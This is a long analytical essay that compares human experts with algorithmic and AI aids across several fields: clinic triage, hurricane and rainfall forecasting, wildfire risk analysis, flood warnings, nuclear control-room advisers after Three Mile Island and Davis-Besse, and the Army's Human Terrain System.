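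The academics may have been partly right. They had more training, and much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom the model often picked out. A doctor reading the file is more likely to think about the risk of a stroke in ten years, while one who has just talked to a patient with stomach pain may think that a blood-pressure drug isn't the priority or that the patient won't keep taking it.

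The workers could not reliably tell good suggestions from bad. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether each of the model's suggestions would move the worker's plan closer to the doctor's or further from it. Workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would move it closer and 34% of those that would move it further away.

Symptoms missing from the workers' notes could explain the model's poor suggestions, so the researchers reran it with the doctor's description of each patient instead. Its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have taken the plan further from the doctor's. The study doesn't show whether the model judged badly or the doctors had also left things out of their notes.

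Doctors were clearly better at choosing whom to test for malaria. They ordered a test for 24% of patients, against 54% for the workers, and missed only slightly more cases. They were no better at finding anaemia or urinary infections. A clinic that can hire a doctor probably still should, though. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial by Edward Okeke in which adding one doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria improved both care and patients' health. No trial of a language model in these clinics has matched those results.

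### Why models do better on written cases

These results are modest compared with the models' scores on written cases. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six case descriptions. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Doctors with access to GPT-4 failed to benefit from it, perhaps because they wrote poor prompts, clung to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations.

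A second trial suggests that the kind of task matters. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 doctors five cases and asked them to decide what to do next for each patient. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher, as *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The extra time may partly explain the higher scores, since doctors who think for longer might do better anyway.

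Neither trial shows that the model would be a better clinician than the doctors. Before anyone can write a vignette, somebody has to question the patient, examine them, choose the tests and decide which findings are worth mentioning. A vignette about Njeri's patient would say that the baby had a heart murmur, which would point any competent doctor or model to a heart defect. In the clinic, he seemed to have only a cold until somebody listened to his chest. Vignettes mostly leave out the skill Dawes thought people were best at, knowing what to look for.

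Newer systems can do some of the questioning. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes the use of AMIE, a Google system, with real patients who had urgent complaints at an academic primary-care practice. Patients described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat, and it suggested possible diagnoses. Although AMIE had no access to medical records, its diagnoses and management plans were of similar overall quality to those of the practice's doctors. This is a stronger result than a high score on a vignette, because AMIE had to obtain the history itself. However, it couldn't feel an abdomen or listen to a chest. The study also had no randomised comparison, so it can't show whether patients would do better with AMIE.

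Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, which was already behind OpenAI's best models when the first study appeared in July 2025, and far stronger ones have come out since. OpenAI argued at the time that the main obstacle had become how clinics used the models, rather than the models themselves. That fits what happened with Penda's red warnings, since most were sound but officers ignored many of them. It fits the results from Kano less well, because a third of the model's suggestions there would have taken the plan further from the doctor's. A better model might help a good deal in Kano, though health workers would still have to examine the patient and decide which suggestions to follow.

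## Forecasters sent to fires and emergency centres, and the models they use

Weather forecasters usually find out within days whether a forecast was good, whereas researchers in Nairobi had to phone patients and convene panels of doctors to judge a model's advice. Forecasters also see thousands of cases, so their job comes close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Because they start from computer models whose output stays on file, researchers can measure how much the forecaster added.

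### How to score a forecast

Counting correct forecasts doesn't work for heavy rain. Most of the United States gets less than an inch on most days, so a forecaster who never predicted an inch would nearly always be right. Forecasters use the threat score instead. They divide the map into squares and check, for each square, whether the forecast was for at least an inch in 24 hours and whether that much fell. With $h$ hits, $m$ misses and $f$ false alarms, the score is

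$$T = \frac{h}{h + m + f}.$$

Squares that were correctly forecast to stay below an inch don't count. Suppose a forecaster predicts an inch in 100 squares, and an inch falls in 100 squares, 40 of them among those predicted. That makes 40 hits, 60 misses and 60 false alarms, so the score is 40/160, or 0.25, where 1 would be perfect. Small errors of position lower the score sharply. If a forecaster draws a band of rain with the right shape but too far east, it counts as a miss where the rain fell and as a false alarm where it didn't.

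For temperature, the usual score is the average size of the error in degrees.

### Rain and temperature at the Weather Prediction Center

The Weather Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, issues rain and temperature forecasts for the whole country. In 2014 its own staff (Novak, Bailey and colleagues) published *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*. The paper compares the center's forecasters with their models, using rainfall scores going back to 1960 and about 30 years of temperature forecasts.

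Over two decades, the forecasters' threat scores for predicting an inch of rain the next day were 20% to 40% higher than those of the two main American models. The models improved quickly, with the score of one, the Global Forecast System (GFS), rising from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. But the forecasters improved too, and their lead hardly shrank. At its long-run rate of improvement, the GFS would have needed about 13 years to match the forecasters' 2012 score, and a similar calculation for 2001 had given 14. The forecasters' lead over the better European model was only 5% to 15%, though it had nearly doubled in five years.

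Some of this lead came from newer observations, because the forecasters issued their rain forecast five hours after the GFS output arrived.

Model output statistics are equations that correct a model's raw output using past relationships with local weather. The forecasters' advantage over them in predicting temperature shrank over 30 years, but grew again from about 2005, to roughly 5%. Novak and colleagues suggest it grew because in 2004 the forecasters began setting weights for the various models on a screen and letting software blend them, and because by 2008 they could rely on getting the European model. Their forecasts for three to seven days ahead were 4% to 5% more accurate even than statistical forecasts that came out four hours later.

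These forecasters also improved the statistical temperature forecast when they overrode it. Slight changes reduced its error by about 5%. Changes of 8°F (4.4°C) or more were rare, but they were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. Most of the bail judges, who got far less feedback, did worse when they overrode their algorithm.

The forecasters lost their lead when compared with stronger automatic forecasts. For rain, the centre had built one that combined many models. It relied more on a smooth average of all the models where they disagreed, and kept more of the detail from the sharpest few where they agreed. It then corrected the amounts for known biases and adjusted them for terrain. In 2012 it scored about the same as the forecasters for an inch of rain, both one and three days ahead. It also matched them for three inches, an extreme amount for which people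 are supposed to do best. For temperatures five to seven days ahead, a corrected average of the European model's runs was significantly more accurate than the forecasters.

Averaging works here, as it did for Goldberg's 29 psychologists, because separate errors partly cancel. Novak and colleagues concluded that it was premature to claim that people were still better, which is notable because their centre was evaluating its own forecasters. However, the toughest comparison covered only two years and two kinds of weather, and a national average can hide the rare storm in which a forecaster's departure from the models matters most.

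### AI models and hurricane tracks

Specialists at the National Hurricane Center in Miami issue an official forecast every six hours of a storm's position and wind strength up to five days ahead. They use physics-based models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers, and consensus aids, which combine several models. In 2025 they also began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind. These learn from decades of past weather and run much faster than the physics-based models.

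Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, scored the official forecasts and the models on the same storms at the same times. These are the average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles (one is 1.85 km):

| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic: official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic: DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
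| Atlantic: GFS | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific: official | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Eastern Pacific: GFS | 30.0 | 54.5 | 78.2 | 119.0 | 159.1 |

Some seasons are easier to forecast than others, so the centre also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

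$$s = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}.$$

Here $e_f$ is the forecast's error and $e_b$ is the error of a statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no data on today's atmosphere. For three-day Atlantic forecasts, $e_b$ was 293.5 miles, so the official forecast had a skill of 72% and DeepMind's model had a skill of 77%.

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's lead in the Atlantic as slight, but its errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the official ones for the first three days. The official forecast was marginally better at five days. In the eastern Pacific, the model's four-day errors were 27% smaller. These figures for 2025 tracks contradict their colleague Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science and operations officer, who maintained in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026)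 that the official forecast was more skilful than any individual model.

The specialists could consult DeepMind's forecasts while writing their own, so the table compares people who had the aid with the aid alone. On average, they would have predicted tracks better by copying DeepMind's forecasts. But they had no way of knowing during the 2025 season that a new model would beat a dozen others.

The 2026 season was a fairer test because everyone knew the model's record. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026), a tropical weather newsletter, reported figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. By 6 September, DeepMind's track forecasts were again more accurate than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days. A strong El Niño brought a quiet Atlantic season and a record number of Pacific storms, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season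 wrap-up* (2026). Much of DeepMind's lead therefore probably comes from the Pacific, where its model had also done best the year before.

Specialists and models are closer in accuracy when they forecast wind strength. In 2025 the specialists' official forecasts were about as accurate as DeepMind's in the Atlantic and more accurate in the eastern Pacific. The specialists were also better at forecasting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day. Between 2023 and 2025 they caught more of these episodes than the models and had a better threat score. But DeepMind's model was available for only the last of those three seasons, so this lead is mostly over older models.

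### What the hurricane specialists still do

The official forecast is less accurate partly because the specialists wait to see whether a shift in a model's forecast lasts before they move the official track very far. A model may put landfall in one place at noon and somewhere quite different at six, and a county that has begun an evacuation can't easily reverse it. Lowry reports that the centre knowingly accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecast steady. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in 2026, DeepMind's track errors were much smaller than the official ones, but at first its forecasts jumped around far more.

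The official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 were steadier than those of the leading models. But steadiness alone is a weak reason to keep a person, because software can also average a new run with earlier ones. To have an advantage, the specialist would have to know which shifts are real. These comparisons did not measure whether emergency managers make better decisions with a steadier but somewhat less accurate forecast.

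In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, says the specialists decide which models best fit a particular storm and blend them. They also study live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's present structure, which Brown says an algorithm doesn't do. In 2026 the centre added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, so specialists who start from one of those aids now start partly from the AI forecast.

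Forecasters need some knowledge of models' faults to choose between them. In 2025 the European Centre's AI model showed promise in forecasting storm tracks, but its forecasts of wind strength were worse than simple statistics from past storms. A specialist who knew this could use its track forecasts and ignore its wind forecasts. In August 2026 the model's developers introduced a correction that cut the error in wind strength by a factor of three in their tests on the 2025 storms. A specialist no longer needs to remember a fault once someone has measured it well enough to correct it.

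### Meteorologists at the fire

The National Weather Service has sent forecasters to wildfires since 1928. The Fire Weather Testbed, a US government programme that evaluates forecasting tools, counts 124 active incident meteorologists, as these forecasters are called, including 36 trainees. An incident commander, who runs the response to a large fire, can request one. Matt Jeglum of the Weather Service describes a typical posting as 14 days of 14 to 16 hours each, starting at 4:45 a.m. Incident meteorologists bring a laptop, a handheld weather meter and a kit for measuring the air higher up. They carry the same emergency shelters as the crews and may sleep in the same camp. In 2021 they made a record 217 deployments, according to the National Weather Service (2022).

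A meteorologist at the fire can take local measurements, which should help because a regional forecast can easily miss the wind in one canyon. The meteorologist also learns the day's plan. Suppose a crew intends to burn off vegetation along a ridge road, which is safe only while the wind blows from the west. The regional forecast may correctly show the wind turning north in the late afternoon, but it doesn't show that this will happen an hour before the crew finishes. A meteorologist who heard the plan at the morning briefing can object on the spot. If a thunderstorm builds at two o'clock and threatens to bring gusts sooner, the meteorologist can interrupt the commander.

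Software could also send a warning, but someone would have to enter where the crew was, which wind direction would endanger it and how long it needed to get out, and update all three whenever the plan changed. The Boston pharmacist had a similar advantage over a prescribing alert.

The only evidence that incident meteorologists improve decisions or save lives is testimony. *NWS Incident Meteorologist On-Site Decision Support*, an account from the Weather Service, relays reports from commanders that the forecasters helped them make life-saving decisions and contain costs. These commanders know the work well, but they can't know what they would have decided with a forecast sent from a distant office. Comparing fires with and without a meteorologist wouldn't settle the question, because commanders request one for large and dangerous fires, which would look worse even if every meteorologist helped.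 A fairer study would compare fires where a requested meteorologist was sent with similar fires where none was available, or compare the accuracy of on-site forecasts with that of the forecasts the nearest office would have issued.

### Sending analysts with the analytics

The US Forest Service tried embedding people with a different kind of tool. On its fires, a line officer, usually the local forest manager, sets the overall strategy, and the incident commander carries it out. If the first attempt to put out a fire fails, the officer must record the strategy and the reasons for it in the Wildland Fire Decision Support System, which also contains models of fire behaviour. Earlier researchers found that the system's outputs often came too late, were hard to interpret and had little connection with what crews were doing.

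In 2016 the agency made it a priority to keep firefighters out of unnecessary danger, and as part of that effort it sent Risk Management Assistance teams to some large fires in 2017 and 2018. The teams included both experienced line officers and analysts. They brought maps of where crews would find it hardest to fight the fire, and maps from a machine-learning model, trained on past fires, of where a fire was most likely to stop. They also helped the local officer compare strategies, including letting crews fall back to a safer line instead of attacking the fire's edge.

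For *A Qualitative Study on the US Forest Service's Risk Management Assistance Efforts*, Schultz, Miller and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 line officers who had received a team. Most valued the analysis, but they generally said it hadn't changed their decisions. It made them more confident in what they had already decided and helped them explain it. One called the team "an insurance policy" for when Washington asked about a fire costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The same officer brought in county commissioners, tribal representatives and industry leaders to watch the presentations, and thought this reduced their mistrust.

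Part of the trouble was that some teams arrived after the officer had committed to a strategy, and a few officers felt second-guessed. One complained that the evacuation data didn't match conditions on the ground. About half of the officers particularly valued having an experienced colleague to talk to, which suggests that the team members were at least as useful as the maps.

Incentives may matter more than either the forecasters or their models. One officer told Schultz and colleagues that people accept an injury during an attack on a fire as part of the job, but blame the officer if someone is hurt after the officer has pulled crews back. A map can't change how people assign blame. The interviews were few and took place a year or more after some of the fires, and officers may be reluctant to admit that outsiders changed their minds.

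The agency then dropped the travelling teams so that it could reach more fires. It helped on 11 fires in 2017, all in person, and on 66 in 2020, all remotely. It also put the maps on a public website. Beeton, Aldworth and colleagues (2025), in *The Diffusion of Risk Management Assistance for Wildland Fire Management*, surveyed people who had worked on fires in 2021 and received 94 usable responses covering 69 fires. Most respondents found the tools accurate, relevant and easy to interpret, and just over half used them to frame decisions for the official system. But the response rate is unknown, and people who never opened the website had little reason to answer.

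Beeton and colleagues also interviewed 14 people from two fires in 2022. Some distrusted the maps for good reason, because the maps were based on fixed weather and could show a slope as too difficult on a cool, damp day when crews could work there. In other cases the distrust seemed to make the response worse. One line officer described teams rejecting the large containment area on a map and drawing their own line from experience, only for the fire to burn over that line or never reach it. Nobody counted how often the map was right in such disputes.

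An incident commander told the researchers that without an expert present, "the dots are probably not going to get connected", because most people on these teams have other jobs and rarely use the tools. Many of those surveyed also wanted money for qualified analysts. The Forest Service has moved back towards using experts, and *Innovation to support wildfire risk-based decision-making* (Buettner, Aldworth and colleagues) describes a newer process that combines the maps with expert coaching, much as Penda's clinics did with their champions. Neither evaluation of the assistance programme measured injuries, cost or area burned, and nobody can observe how a fire would have turned out under the rejected strategy.

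### Staff cuts and the Texas floods

In the first half of 2025 the National Weather Service lost nearly 600 people, more than a tenth of its staff, through dismissals, buyouts and early retirement. Several offices launched fewer weather balloons, whose measurements feed the models. In the early hours of 4 July, the Guadalupe River in central Texas rose more than 20 feet in under two hours. The floods killed more than 130 people across the region, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp. Some Democratic politicians suggested that the cuts had contributed, and Senator Chuck Schumer asked for an investigation into whether they had.

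The record of warnings doesn't support the simplest version of that charge. The local forecast office issued a flood watch early in the afternoon of 3 July. At 1:14 the next morning it issued a flash-flood warning for Kerr County, where most of the victims died, and at 4:03 a.m. it issued its most urgent alert. A meteorologist there said up to five forecasters were on duty that night instead of the usual two. The employees' union, which had opposed the cuts, said the office had enough people to issue timely warnings. The watch underestimated how much rain would fall, but forecasters everywhere struggle to predict exactly where a slow-moving storm will drop the most.

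The office did have vacancies, however. Its warning coordination meteorologist, Paul Yura, had taken early retirement in April, and nobody had replaced him. This job is the nearest equivalent in an ordinary forecast office to the meteorologist in the fire camp, and whoever holds it spends much of the year planning with local officials how they will respond to warnings.

The worst failures that night came after the warnings went out. Kerr County had no flood sirens along the river. Its emergency coordinator later testified that he had been ill and asleep. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked a dispatcher to send residents a phone alert, and the dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve it. A Weather Service coordinator who knew these officials might have phoned them at home, or persuaded them months earlier to let dispatchers send alerts themselves. But Yura had held that post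 for years without the county acquiring sirens, so filling it would not necessarily have changed the outcome. The times of the warnings show that the forecasters were at work, but not how the vacancy affected the response. In August 2025 the Weather Service received permission to hire 450 people.

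## Engineers and safety displays in nuclear control rooms after Three Mile Island

After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the owners of nuclear plants to put an engineer on every shift, install a computer display of the plant's key safety readings and rewrite their emergency procedures, among many other changes. Expert advice was therefore compulsory for them, whereas an incident commander at a wildfire can do without a meteorologist. The order gave control rooms an embedded expert and two kinds of decision aid, the display and the procedures, to deal with the same problem.

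### How the operators misread the plant

The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water in a sealed loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This water passed through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water, called feedwater, into steam that drove a turbine. The feedwater also carried heat away from the reactor. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, so a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down.

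Before dawn on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let out excess pressure. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the controls had signalled the valve to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Coolant kept escaping, the pressure fell and some of the remaining water boiled. The steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, a tank whose level the operators used to judge how much water was in the loop, so the level rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned in training not to let this tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost coolant. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve to stop the leak. One of the operators later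 testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it. About half of the reactor core melted.

The new procedures addressed the misdiagnosis. Under the old ones, operators decided what kind of accident they had and then opened the matching instructions, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong actions. Under the new symptom-based procedures, operators act on instrument readings instead. If the coolant is close to boiling, for example, they keep the emergency pumps running, whatever the cause.

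The safety parameter display system was designed to help operators find the important readings among hundreds of gauges and alarms. It was meant to show at a glance whether the nuclear reaction was under control, the core was cool, the coolant loop was intact, and radiation and conditions in the containment building were normal.

The engineer, called the shift technical advisor, was there to question the crew's explanation. Someone who wasn't working the controls might notice that falling pressure and a rising water level didn't fit that explanation. At Three Mile Island, the supervisor from the next shift seems to have provided a similar check, but two hours too late.

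### An adviser without authority

The NRC wanted these advisers on shift by the start of 1980. They needed a degree in engineering or science, or its equivalent, and training in how their plant would behave in an accident. Between emergencies, they were supposed to study equipment failures and other operating experience. They did not command the operators or work the controls, so they had more freedom to think, but the crew could ignore their advice.

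Experienced operators did not always welcome this arrangement. An adviser might have an engineering degree but no operator's licence, and had to tell people with many more years in the control room that they were misunderstanding the plant. The Boston pharmacist also lacked authority, but earned the doctors' trust by correcting orders every morning. Serious reactor emergencies are rare, so a shift adviser could spend years in the job without a chance to show that the advice was good.

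### The night at Davis-Besse

The remedies had a severe test on 9 June 1985 at Davis-Besse, a plant on Lake Erie in Ohio run by the Toledo Edison company. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) reconstructs the night from computer records and interviews with the crew:

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:35 | One of the two main feedwater pumps fails, and the reactor shuts down |
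| 1:36 | Two valves close for no good reason, cutting off steam to the other main pump |
| 1:41 | An operator presses the wrong buttons, and both backup pumps stop soon afterwards |
| 1:44 | Operators leave the control room to restart equipment by hand |
| 1:49 | Both steam generators are now "dry" by the definition in the emergency procedure |
| 1:51 | A small startup pump begins to deliver water, and the relief valve sticks open |
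| 1:53–1:55 | The two backup pumps begin to deliver water |
| 2:04 | The plant is essentially stable |

The operator who pressed the wrong buttons was trying to start the backup supply slightly before it would have started automatically, as his training encouraged. The buttons were in two columns of five, low on a panel behind the main console. He needed the fourth pair but pressed the top pair, which shut off both steam generators as if their steam pipes had burst. He had never used these buttons, and his training simulator didn't include them. Toledo Edison had told the NRC in January that the buttons were among the controls most in need of redesign, and it expected to finish the work in late 1986.

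The shift supervisor corrected the mistake within about a minute. But two valves that should then have reopened stayed shut, and both backup pumps had stopped because their turbines were spinning too fast. Nobody could fix either problem from the control room.

Four equipment operators, who work out in the plant, ran to the pumps and valves with keys for the padlocks. The assistant shift supervisor went to start the small pump. Until that January, an operator could have started it with one switch. But Toledo Edison had isolated it for fear that its pipes might burst and damage the backup pumps, so starting it now took five actions in four places. Other operators had needed 15 to 20 minutes in practice runs, but he did it in about four minutes.

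The first two operators to reach the backup pumps had never restarted that type of pump. One man was so afraid of damaging the valve that he didn't turn the wheel hard enough to open it. A more experienced colleague arrived, used a wrench and restarted both pumps. The training coordinator said the two men had received instruction in this task, but how hard to pull on a stiff valve is tacit knowledge, and they hadn't practiced it. NRC investigators estimated that the pumps could have been running again about five minutes sooner if the men had practiced.

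In all, the plant went without feedwater for nearly 12 minutes, and the investigators counted 12 malfunctions. An earlier analysis by the reactor's manufacturer, using cautious assumptions, suggested that if nobody intervened, the core would start to be uncovered about 37 minutes after a complete loss of feedwater.

### What the adviser and the display contributed

The shift technical advisor was asleep when the reactor shut down. He was working a 24-hour shift and had a room in an office building about half a mile from the plant. He was supposed to reach the control room within 10 minutes of a call, and he ran to his car when the phone rang. He had held the post since January, and this was his first reactor shutdown as advisor.

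He arrived about 15 minutes after the shutdown, around the time the small pump began delivering water. The crew gave him the emergency plan and asked him to notify the authorities. At 2:11 he phoned the NRC and reported that the plant had lost all feedwater, but not that the steam generators had dried out or that the loss had lasted almost 12 minutes. He hadn't been there and didn't fully understand what had happened, and he gave the crew no technical advice.

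The display did not help either, because both of its channels were out of service before the emergency began. They were meant to back each other up, but similar faults had cut both screens off from their computers. The display broke down so often that the operators had learned not to depend on it. The plant's operating rules did not require it to work.

The crew could have used the display, which would have tracked the water level and the trend in steam pressure in the steam generators. The emergency procedure called for a drastic form of cooling if both steam generators were dry and there was no feedwater. The operators would pump water into the reactor and deliberately let hot, radioactive coolant escape into the containment building. A steam generator counted as dry if its water level was below 8 inches, or if its pressure was below 960 pounds per square inch and falling. But the level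 gauge in the control room ran from 0 to 250 inches, which made 8 inches very hard to read, and no instrument there recorded the trend in steam pressure.

The plant reached the point where the procedure required this cooling, but nobody in the control room knew. The shift supervisor later called it "a pretty drastic step" and said he had wanted to wait until the procedures required it. He also knew it would contaminate the building and keep the plant shut for days. One operator had suggested it twice, and the operations superintendent had told the supervisor by phone to prepare for it if a backup pump wasn't working within a minute. The supervisor held off, and the pumps came back in time.

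The adviser's absence may explain only part of the delay. The assistant supervisor had been reading the emergency procedure aloud, but left it open at the section on loss of cooling and went to find out why the backup system had failed. An engineer with no other duties could have picked up the procedure and kept checking the criteria. Without the display, though, that engineer would have struggled to see that the steam generators were dry. The expert and the aid would therefore have depended on each other, whereas the pharmacists and software in Boston may have been catching the same errors.

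The adviser might also have made no difference. Two people, one of them senior to the supervisor, were already recommending or preparing for the drastic cooling, and he waited anyway. The crew's most urgent problem was that its pumps and valves were shut down in locked rooms, and fixing that required hands-on work much more than an engineer's advice.

The symptom-based procedures worked better that night. Toledo Edison had introduced them in a loose-leaf book that January. The supervisor told NRC investigators that before January he might have needed three or four procedures at once. The investigators concluded that the book had helped, as had new meters that showed how close the coolant was to boiling. They gave the most credit to training in how the plant behaves when something goes wrong, another change made after Three Mile Island.

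The value of that training is clearest in the operator's response to the relief valve. At 1:51 it stuck open, as the one at Three Mile Island had in 1979, while the panel indicated that it had closed. After the 1979 accident, plants had added a sensor that detects flow through the valve by sound, but its dial was about seven feet away and the operator didn't look at it. He checked the level in the pressuriser instead, the same reading that had misled the operators at Three Mile Island, and wrongly concluded that the valve was shut. But when the pressure kept falling, he correctly closed the backup valve as a precaution, within about half a minute of the relief valve opening. A later NRC review found that the sticking valve had still made the recovery harder.

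An adviser might have been more useful in the weeks before the accident, because the other half of the job was studying equipment failures. The investigators traced the accident mainly to Toledo Edison's habit of treating faults superficially. In April, a technician had revived a dead neutron detector by tapping the front of its cabinet, and the plant declared it fit for use without looking for the cause. On 2 June, both main feedwater pumps stopped unexpectedly. Some of the company's staff had reservations about restarting with the problem unsolved, but senior managers decided not to wait, and one of those pumps set off the emergency a week later. The people who noticed the danger had no power to delay the restart, and an adviser would have had none either.

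### What became of the display and the adviser

Other plants besides Davis-Besse had poor displays. In 1989 the NRC reported that a large share of the systems it had reviewed did not fully meet its requirements. Some were slow or often out of service. Others left out readings that operators needed, spread them over too many screens or showed figures from failed sensors as if they were valid. Most of these are ordinary engineering faults, but plants had little reason to fix them quickly if they could keep running with the display switched off. Operators also had little reason to practise with a screen that might be blank in an emergency.

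The adviser's post changed more deliberately, through a policy the NRC adopted in October 1985 and sent to plant owners in a letter the following year. Plants could keep a separate adviser or give the job to one of the licensed senior operators already required on each shift. The NRC's *Issue 175*, a later review of staffing, describes the letter as encouraging the combined post.

The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety had endorsed combining the jobs as early as December 1982, so Davis-Besse wasn't the reason for this change. The committee supported a proposed rule along these lines, while acknowledging that it was a move away from an adviser independent of the operating staff. NRC staff expected such a rule to improve diagnosis on shift and bring engineers and operators closer together.

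The combined post solves several of the problems described above. A senior operator with an engineering education is in or near the control room, knows the crew and the equipment, and can give orders, so the crew doesn't have to wait for an adviser they don't know to drive half a mile. But the adviser's post was originally created to put someone in the room who wasn't busy running the plant. At Davis-Besse, while the steam generators boiled dry, the shift supervisor was on the phone for part of the time and his assistant was out opening valves. If either had also been the adviser, the crew would have had no engineer free to watch the readings.

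### When following the procedure isn't enough

The new procedures did not settle how much thinking operators still had to do. One view was that they needed only to read each step correctly and carry it out. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested this view for the NRC in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, using the training simulators of two plants. Up to 11 crews at each plant worked through two emergencies, which gave 38 cases to analyse. Each crew had four or five members, including a shift supervisor and a shift technical advisor. The researchers filmed the crews and looked for actions that no step called for.

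One emergency was a leak from the reactor's high-pressure loop into a low-pressure cooling system. A relief valve on that system sent radioactive water to a tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst. The first alarms therefore pointed to an ordinary leak inside the building, and the procedures led the crews to the instructions for that kind of leak. Later, a pipe broke elsewhere in the plant or, in the second plant's version, the water leaked into another cooling system.

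At the first plant, the crews eventually reached a step for finding and isolating the leak, but it included no guidance on how to do so. The second plant had a procedure for this type of leak, but the crews could not always reach it by following the steps, because the route depended on readings that didn't yet show the problem. Most crews at both plants worked out for themselves where the water was going, using pipe diagrams and alarm printouts. They also had to keep working through the procedures to cool the reactor and reduce its pressure. Doing both at once was one of the hardest parts of the exercise.

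The other emergency resembled both Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse. The plant lost its feedwater, and a relief valve leaked although the panel showed it as closed. Efforts to restore cooling would also lower the pressure, so the crews had to notice that the pressure was falling further than their actions could explain, and most of them did.

At one plant the feedwater never came back. A note in the procedure allowed the crew to start the emergency injection of water if conditions "degraded", but didn't define the word. Injection would help make up for the leak but might delay the return of normal cooling. Most crews didn't realise the choice was theirs, and few showed signs of weighing the two risks. Most let conditions get worse until they reached a point where the instructions were more explicit.

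At the other plant the crews did restore the feedwater. The procedure then sent them back to the instructions they had been following, some of which would have undone the repair and cut off the cooling again. Most crews saw this and skipped those steps, so they were right to override the decision aid. The procedure writers had foreseen the conflict and, in their background document, left it to the operators' judgement.

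The same freedom also allowed crews to make mistakes. Two of the crews that decided against emergency injection first blamed the falling pressure on their own cooling of the plant, when the cause was a leaking relief valve. In every scenario, at least one crew (about 10%) had trouble finding the source of the problem and dealing with it.

Roth and colleagues concluded that the procedures had greatly reduced the need to improvise, but that operators still had to form their own picture of the plant and check the instructions against it. This fits the view of the NRC investigators at Davis-Besse, who thought it impractical to write detailed steps for events beyond those the plant was designed to withstand. But Roth's team designed their emergencies to expose gaps in the procedures, so the results show that gaps exist and how crews handle them, but not how often they would matter in a real emergency.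 The crews also knew they were in a training exercise and had reason to expect something unusual.

The paper suggested displays to help operators work out what is happening, a task at which computers had already shown some promise. It describes an earlier, smaller study in which an AI program built to imitate operators' reasoning worked on two versions of the same hidden leak. The program detected disturbances sooner than the human crews and followed up their implications more thoroughly. But only one crew of two training instructors worked on each version, and the program did not have to work through the emergency procedures at the same time.

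The simulator results provide less support for having an independent adviser. The procedures left some work undone, such as tracing a leak while others carry out the steps, and this is close to the role the NRC had in mind for the adviser in 1979. But every crew had an adviser, so the study can't show whether having one helped, or whether another experienced operator would have been just as useful. The two crews that missed the leaking relief valve also had an adviser, who didn't have to drive in from half a mile away as the engineer at Davis-Besse did.

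## Social scientists with army brigades: the Human Terrain System, 2007 to 2014

From 2007 to 2014 the US Army's Human Terrain System placed civilian social scientists with combat brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan. "Human terrain" was the army's name for the society in which it was fighting. Unlike American nuclear plants, which had to add a display and an adviser at about the same time, the US military first tried software alone to help its officers in Iraq understand the local people. It turned to embedded experts after the software failed in the field.

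### The database that needed a person

By 2004 insurgents in Iraq were relying heavily on home-made bombs, and technical countermeasures weren't stopping them. Soldiers knew little about who planted the bombs or why, and when a unit's tour ended, most of what it had learned about local families and tribes left with it. Hriar Cabayan, a Pentagon science adviser, brought in the anthropologist Montgomery McFate to help design a database for soldiers' laptops, called Cultural Preparation of the Environment. The database cost $1.2 million to build and test, according to Sims's history of the programme, *The Human Terrain System* (2015).

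The designers struggled to fill it. When they asked several agencies how many tribes lived in Diyala, the trial province, and how the tribes were organised, the answers varied widely. The Iraqi researchers on the project also misreported what they had found.

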